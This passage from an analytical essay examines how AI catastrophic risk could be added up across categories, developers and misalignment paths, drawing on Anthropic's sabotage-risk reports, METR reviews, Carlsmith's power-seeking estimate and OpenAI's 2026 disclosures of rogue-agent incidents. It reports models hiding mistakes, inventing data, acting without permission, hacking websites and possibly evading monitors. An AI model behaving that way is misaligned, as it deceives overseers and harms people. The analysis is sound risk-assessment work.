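This approach could include a limit on the total. A developer with ten categories and a total limit of 1 per cent per year could assign 0.1 per cent to each, then set each capability threshold where its experts estimate the risk would reach that level. The release decision would still depend on capability tests, but the thresholds would be lower than if each category were allowed the whole 1 per cent. The weak step is estimating what level of capability corresponds to a given risk. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a threshold meant to correspond to 0.1 per cent might correspond to 0.01 or 1 per cent.

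Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt the nuclear method more directly in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors start with aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace the steps by which each aspect could lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from possible harms. They then assign each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results in a report card with aggregated risk estimates.

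That makes it one of the few methods designed to produce a total for an AI system. Starting from aspects of the system should also help assessors find harms that fall between the usual categories. But the total can be no more precise than the bands. If ten independent risks each fall in a band from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one occurs is between about 1 and 9.6 per cent. Even this wide range could be useful. It is entirely below a limit of 20 per cent, but if the limit were 5 per cent, assessors would need to refine some of their estimates.

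SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has built more detailed models of one category of misuse, cyberattacks. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine kinds of attack and divides each into steps. For each kind, experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. Both groups based their estimates on AI models' scores on tests of hacking ability, and SaferAI combined the estimates by running many random simulations.

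Breaking an attack down in this way can reveal an increase that no single factor would. Suppose 100 groups each attack twice a year, with a 5 per cent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 30 per cent, the result is

130 × 2.6 × 0.065 × $1.3 million ≈ $28.6 million.

Four fairly modest changes have nearly tripled the expected damage. A reviewer who looked at each change separately might have dismissed them all.

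The results are in units that analysts can add, unlike ratings such as "low". But the sum would leave out some cybercrime, because it would cover only nine kinds of attack. It could also count the same criminals twice if they move from one kind of attack to another. And test scores become less informative about damage as models approach full marks, because further improvements no longer change the score. Anthropic has already had this problem with its best task-based tests of automated AI research.

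SaferAI's approach would be harder to apply to biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common enough for experts to check at least some of their figures against past losses, but biological attacks that kill thousands of people are so rare that experts would have to estimate even the baseline largely by judgement. A total for all misuse would therefore combine some fairly well-supported numbers with others that are close to guesses. As with reactors, assessors would need to record how well supported each part is.

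### The case for separate categories

Few people can judge both whether a model helps with a virus and whether it can break into a bank. The tests also differ. Anthropic's biology trial needed scientists, graders and two days of work per participant, while a hacking test can run on a computer and check automatically whether the model got in. The safeguards are partly separate too. A biologist with approved access to Mythos needs fewer restrictions on biology, but that is no reason to relax the restrictions on hacking. Anthropic could not tell from a single risk score which filter to strengthen.

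These are strong reasons to analyse the categories separately, but not reasons to avoid adding up the results afterwards. Earthquake and fire specialists at a nuclear plant also use different data and methods, and their results are still combined into one core damage frequency. Someone could likewise add the biology team's estimate to the cyber team's without the biology team having to understand hacking.

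A limit on total risk creates its own danger if it replaces the separate limits. Under a total limit of 1 per cent, a developer could pass with a 0.9 per cent risk from biology and almost none from anything else. It could also offset weaker biological safeguards by improving cybersecurity, even though different people would be harmed. Developers could prevent this by also keeping a limit for each category, as in the 2022 nuclear standard.

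Critics might also object that a total would make guesses look more precise than they are. A company that wanted to release a model could choose convenient estimates, and a figure of 0.7 per cent would look more scientific than "low". This objection is serious when the company does its own sums, because current frameworks already depend heavily on internal judgement. Publishing the estimate for each category, with a range and reasons, would at least let outsiders change a doubtful number and see how the total changed, which they cannot do if they are told only that the model is below a threshold.

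Until developers have better estimates, they could count, before each release, the categories in which the model came close to the threshold and identify which safeguards those categories share. This would not give a probability, but it would distinguish a model far below every threshold from one just below four of them. Separate verdicts of "not crossed" do not show that difference.

### Many developers below the same limit

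Even a limit on a developer's total risk would apply to only one developer. If twelve developers each kept their annual risk of causing a catastrophe to 1 per cent, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be about 11 per cent. If each had the 7.7 per cent risk from the earlier example, the chance would be about 62 per cent. This is the same conflict as that between the town councils and the country in Lundgren and Stefánsson's argument.

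For misuse, though, the developers' risks are not independent, because an attacker can choose among their models. Suppose the annual chance of a certain attack is 0.1 per cent if no available model can help with it and 2 per cent if at least one can. Twelve developers each release an equally helpful model. Each developer can truthfully say that its model's marginal risk is zero, since the attacker would use another if that one were withdrawn. Together, the twelve models raise the annual chance of the attack by 1.9 percentage points.

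Some company policies leave room for this reasoning. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company may be right that strict safeguards on its own model would achieve little while a rival's model has none. But if a second company relaxes its safeguards for that reason, the first has less to gain from restoring its own, and a third can cite both to justify doing the same.

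Dividing a national risk budget among the developers would not solve this problem. If eleven of the twelve developers cut the risk from their models to a twelfth of the old limit and the last did nothing, the attacker would use the last developer's model and the chance of an attack would still be 2 per cent. A minimum standard of safeguards for every model with the dangerous ability would reduce the risk more. The standard would also have to cover models whose developers publish the files needed to run them, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

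Budgets make more sense for harms that grow with each additional developer, such as thefts of unreleased models from companies with separate security systems. If twelve companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of such a theft in a year, lowering each chance to 0.1 per cent reduces the chance of at least one theft from about 11 per cent to 1.2 per cent. A regulator would need to know which kind of risk it faced before deciding whether to divide a limit among companies or impose the same safeguards on all. Under the EU Code, each developer assesses the overall risk from its own model, so someone else would have to assess the combined risk from all the models.

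## AI misalignment assessed one path at a time

Misalignment risk comes from an AI model acting in ways that its developer did not intend and would object to, whereas misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. Anthropic publishes reports on misalignment risk, which it has also called sabotage risk. In them, it lists several paths by which a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe, judges each one separately, and then gives a single rating for all of them.

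### From eight paths to one rating

The first report was a pilot about Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and produced 60 pages on nine paths. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and that several threat models had similarly low risk. Because these risks were similar, the total could be several times as large as any one of them.

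Anthropic later promised a report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The company was finding it harder to show that its models were below a threshold for automated AI research, and the tests relied more on subjective judgement than the company liked.

The February 2026 report assesses eight paths for Claude Opus 4.6. Six concern the model's use inside Anthropic, one concerns its use at other AI developers, and one concerns its use in governments. Each path could create the conditions for a catastrophe, though none is a catastrophe in itself. For each path, Anthropic considers how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. It then lists the factors that make success unlikely and grades most of them weak, moderate or strong. It rates the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

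Anthropic does not calculate this rating from the eight judgements. It argues that the paths are "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each gives reasonably high assurance against catastrophe in general. It admits that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks, and claims only that these paths, together with others that have similar risk factors and safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk".

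An assessment can reasonably leave out an unlisted path that the same safeguards would block, much as a nuclear analyst may drop a hazard that another analysis already covers. Leaving out a path is harder to justify if it depends on something nobody considered. If the listed paths have a combined risk of 1 per cent, the unlisted ones add only about 0.05 percentage points when the listed paths make up 95 per cent of the total risk, but 1 percentage point when they make up only half.

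In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz rejects the claim that ruling out the eight paths rules out everything else. A developer has already thought about how to handle the dangers on its own list, so its success with them is weak evidence that it can handle a danger it did not expect. He would give the list more weight if the developer had designed its defences without those particular dangers in mind.

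### A sum without numbers

In August 2026 Anthropic kept eight paths but organised the argument differently. As Mowshowitz describes it, the company divides the risk it covers into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular contexts. The total is the sum, over the three kinds, of

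probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

This approach is closer to a nuclear risk assessment than anything in Anthropic's misuse chapters. Splitting the risk according to the model's condition also makes double counting less likely, because one misaligned model that tries four paths falls under one kind of misalignment. But Anthropic again rates the parts in words, such as "low" and "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz accepts the equation as true by definition but doubts that anyone could measure its terms.

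Even when risks are rated in words, the total cannot be lower than its largest part. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the overall risk must be at least "low". He therefore objects to the company's suggestion that its arguments probably still support "very low". He is inclined to say "medium", but notes that none of these words has a strict definition.

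The overall rating has risen. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. By August the rating was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Because the ratings are not numerical, readers cannot tell whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold.

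### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low, though one disagreement with the argument slightly reduced its confidence. It recommended further tests and better tracking of incidents. METR (2026) also agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6, but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in the rating because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

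A few weeks without incident are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the chance of six weeks without one is 99.9 per cent, and if the annual chance is 10 per cent, it is still 98.8 per cent. Those weeks are better evidence against frequent, smaller failures, which would probably have been noticed in that time.

The February report also rated the risk from automated research as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

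METR's review of the August misalignment chapter was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers with only the report can check whether the rating follows from the evidence in it, but not whether the company's monitoring works as described.

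### One model that tries several paths

Suppose each of eight paths has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to serious harm. The chance that at least one does is between 0.5 and 4 per cent, depending on how the paths are related. It would be 3.9 per cent if the paths were independent, but independence is implausible here because all eight require a misaligned model and the same model could try several of them.

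To see how this changes the total, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is misaligned. A misaligned model tries the paths one after another, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. Any path tried alone then has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm, as before.

| Relation between the eight paths | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 3.9% |
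| One misaligned model tries all eight, and nobody stops it | 2.8% |
| The same, but each attempt has a 60% chance of being caught, which ends the series | 0.7% |
| All succeed together or not at all | 0.5% |

The third row resembles part of Anthropic's argument. The company expects that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw the model, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely, so catching the model on one path would reduce the danger from the others. But if the model can hide its attempts, the second row applies and the total is four times higher.

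The eight judgements also depend on the same evidence. In its February summary of the paths, Anthropic lists the model's lack of inclination to sabotage as a mitigating factor for all eight, grading it strong for three and moderate for five. It also lists monitoring for all eight, but never grades it strong. The company acknowledges that a large change in its findings about alignment, capabilities or safeguards could increase the risk substantially, because most of the paths depend on them.

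In August, the main shared assumption was that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them misbehave without the company noticing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. Anthropic lists that possibility first among the chapter's limitations.

Suppose this assumption has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Each path has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm if it is true and a 4.1 per cent chance if it is false, so the average is still 0.5 per cent per path. If the paths are otherwise independent, the total risk is about 0.8 per cent when the assumption is true and 28 per cent when it is false, or 3.6 per cent overall. About four fifths of that overall risk comes from the 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false. Testing the assumption would therefore be more useful than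 refining the estimate for any single path. Ord and colleagues described the same problem for a single safety argument, but here one flaw affects eight judgements.

Anthropic's February report makes such flaws easier to look for. It lists 13 claims that later events could undermine and gives an example of what would cast doubt on each. If each claim had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing within some period, the chance that at least one failed would be 23 per cent. Anthropic would then have to reconsider part of its argument, but a failed claim would not mean that a catastrophe was likely.

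### Multiplying the steps

A path usually consists of several steps that must all succeed, so its probability is a product. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method for AI risk as a whole in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided one route to catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, can plan, and understand their strategic situation: 65 per cent.
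- People have strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
- It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
- Some systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 per cent.
- The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
- This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95 per cent.

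The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Critics of this method call its characteristic error the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that people who break an event into many steps tend not to consider fully what success at the earlier steps would imply about the later ones, are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and forget that the event could happen in another way. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, put the chance of clearing each at about half, and arrived at 2 per cent. Trump won, although a single surprise does not prove that the estimate was unreasonable.

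Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, put the risk above 77 per cent. A risk of 77 per cent over six steps requires an average probability of about 96 per cent per step, compared with about 61 per cent in Carlsmith's estimate. The philosopher David Thorstad, another reviewer, put the risk at 0.00002 per cent, so agreeing on the steps evidently does little to make people agree on the risk.

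Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each is conditional on the earlier ones. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and Carlsmith's estimates are meant to be conditional in this way. A critic who thinks 5 per cent is too low therefore has to say which step's estimate is too low, or describe a route that the steps leave out. The figure could also be too high, because a detailed story can make each step seem likelier than it is.

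Anthropic's reports are open to the first of Yudkowsky's criticisms. The company argued in February that a catastrophe through a few acts of sabotage would require a series of subtle, difficult steps, and that Opus 4.6 would probably be caught before completing them. If there were ten steps and the model had an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice at each, multiplying would give an 11 per cent chance of escaping notice throughout. But the 80 per cent may be an average. If the model is equally likely to be skilled at hiding, with a 99 per cent chance at each step, or clumsy, with a 61 per cent chance, its chance of getting through all ten is 46 per cent. A model that has escaped notice nine times is probably the skilled kind, so it is very likely to escape notice at the tenth step too.

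### Adding the alternatives

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, even correctly, gives the risk from that scenario alone. Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), argues that the danger does not depend on a single scenario, such as an AI system that improves itself very quickly and takes over the world. A system might also gain enough power to cause a catastrophe more gradually, or with help from people who benefit from giving it more control. Showing that one scenario is unlikely does not rule out the others, and dismissing each in turn leaves out their combined risk, just as in a nuclear assessment. Because the scenarios share some requirements, the sum of their probabilities is only an upper limit on that combined risk.

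In *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argues that several things must all go right for humanity to survive the arrival of very capable AI. The state of the world must allow someone to use it well, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations that build it must behave well. Failure in any one could be enough for disaster.

This argument can understate the chance of survival, just as multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps to disaster can understate the chance of disaster. If each of the three requirements has a 50 per cent chance of being met and they are independent, the chance of survival is only 12.5 per cent. But a world with capable institutions would be more likely to meet all three. If the requirements were always met or missed together, the chance of survival would be 50 per cent.

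One way to check for this is to estimate both the probability of catastrophe and the probability of avoiding it, which must add up to 100 per cent. If a list of steps to disaster gives 5 per cent and a list of steps to survival gives 12.5 per cent, 82.5 per cent is left unexplained, so at least one list must be wrong or incomplete.

### Small harms that weaken one another's defences

In the paths described so far, an unlikely series of events ends in a very large harm. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), calls this the decisive type of risk, in which advanced AI causes an abrupt catastrophe. She contrasts it with an accumulative type, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Her example combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption,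 and violations of rights.

Smaller harms from misalignment may be quite likely, and some are already happening. A probability cutoff would therefore keep them in the analysis, but a requirement that each harm be catastrophic would remove them. Anthropic's February report covered only a few especially prominent catastrophic risks, and the company said it dealt with other concerns through its usage policy and research. Mowshowitz notes that the August report also leaves smaller harms from known misalignment out of the rating.

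Adding up the harms would not be enough either if they make one another worse. Suppose a country has a 1 per cent chance each year of a shock too large for its institutions to handle, and that this chance grows exponentially as the institutions weaken, reaching 10 per cent when they have lost half their strength. Five harms each remove a tenth of the original strength. Each harm alone would raise the annual risk by about 0.6 percentage points, and these separate effects add up to about 2.9 points. Together, the five harms raise the risk by 9 points, so a cap on the sum of their separate effects would miss about two thirds of the increase.

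The result depends on an invented curve, and nobody has the data to draw the real one. A society may also repair some of the damage, and slow harms leave more time for repair than a sudden catastrophe does. Instead of making each other worse, two harms might damage the same institution in the same way, so that the second adds little. Kasirzadeh's argument is a good reason to examine combinations of smaller harms, but it does not establish how likely a collapse is.

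### The incidents of 2026

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. They were the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The cases occurred during training or testing and included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

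By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Ten days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more disclosures would follow but none would be as severe as those already public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

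A count of 19 incidents does not give a rate without the number of times the models could have misbehaved. The count also rose partly because OpenAI had begun to publish such cases systematically. A company that looks harder and reports more will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. The total number of incidents would be about 38 if monitoring caught half of them and about 380 if it caught a twentieth.

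According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 instances during testing, and that three of these involved hacking real websites. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, the risk from a single test seems negligible, but 10 million tests would produce more than 200 such incidents. The rate may not apply to ordinary use, however, because tests of hacking ability encourage models to attack computers.

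Nobody can calculate the risk of catastrophe just by adding up minor incidents. The calculation would also require an estimate of how close each one came to causing serious harm, like the one nuclear engineers made for the Browns Ferry fire. For AI, such estimates would be little better than guesses. But suppose reviewers judged that 17 of OpenAI's cases each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and that the two critical ones each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of catastrophes would be 0.00217, and the two critical cases would account for 92 per cent of it. One more critical case would raise the total by almost half, while ten more minor cases would raise it by less than 5 per cent.

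The incidents are more informative about the assumptions behind the ratings. Anthropic did not notice the three hacked websites until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests, so Mowshowitz questions the company's confidence that it would notice a seriously misaligned model. Anthropic may monitor its internal work more closely than those tests, but the failure is still evidence against the general claim that it would notice. In September, Anthropic said its rating was higher because the incident disclosures had increased its uncertainty.

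The incidents also suggest that the set of paths may be too narrow. In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Mowshowitz says the August version excludes honest mistakes and focuses on intentional harm, although much of the damage he saw in OpenAI's failures was incidental to the models' goals. An assessment limited to deliberate sabotage could find every path unlikely and still omit the kind of failure that had just occurred.

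One incident can raise the estimate of the combined risk even if it adds no harm of its own. In the earlier example, there was a 10 per cent chance that the models could misbehave without the company noticing. If an incident is three times as likely when that is true as when it is false, the 10 per cent rises to 25 per cent, and the combined risk from the eight paths rises from 3.6 to 7.7 per cent. Nineteen incidents would not justify nineteen such increases, because many of OpenAI's cases date from the same two months and may have had the same causes. Each further case from that period would probably add less than the one before.
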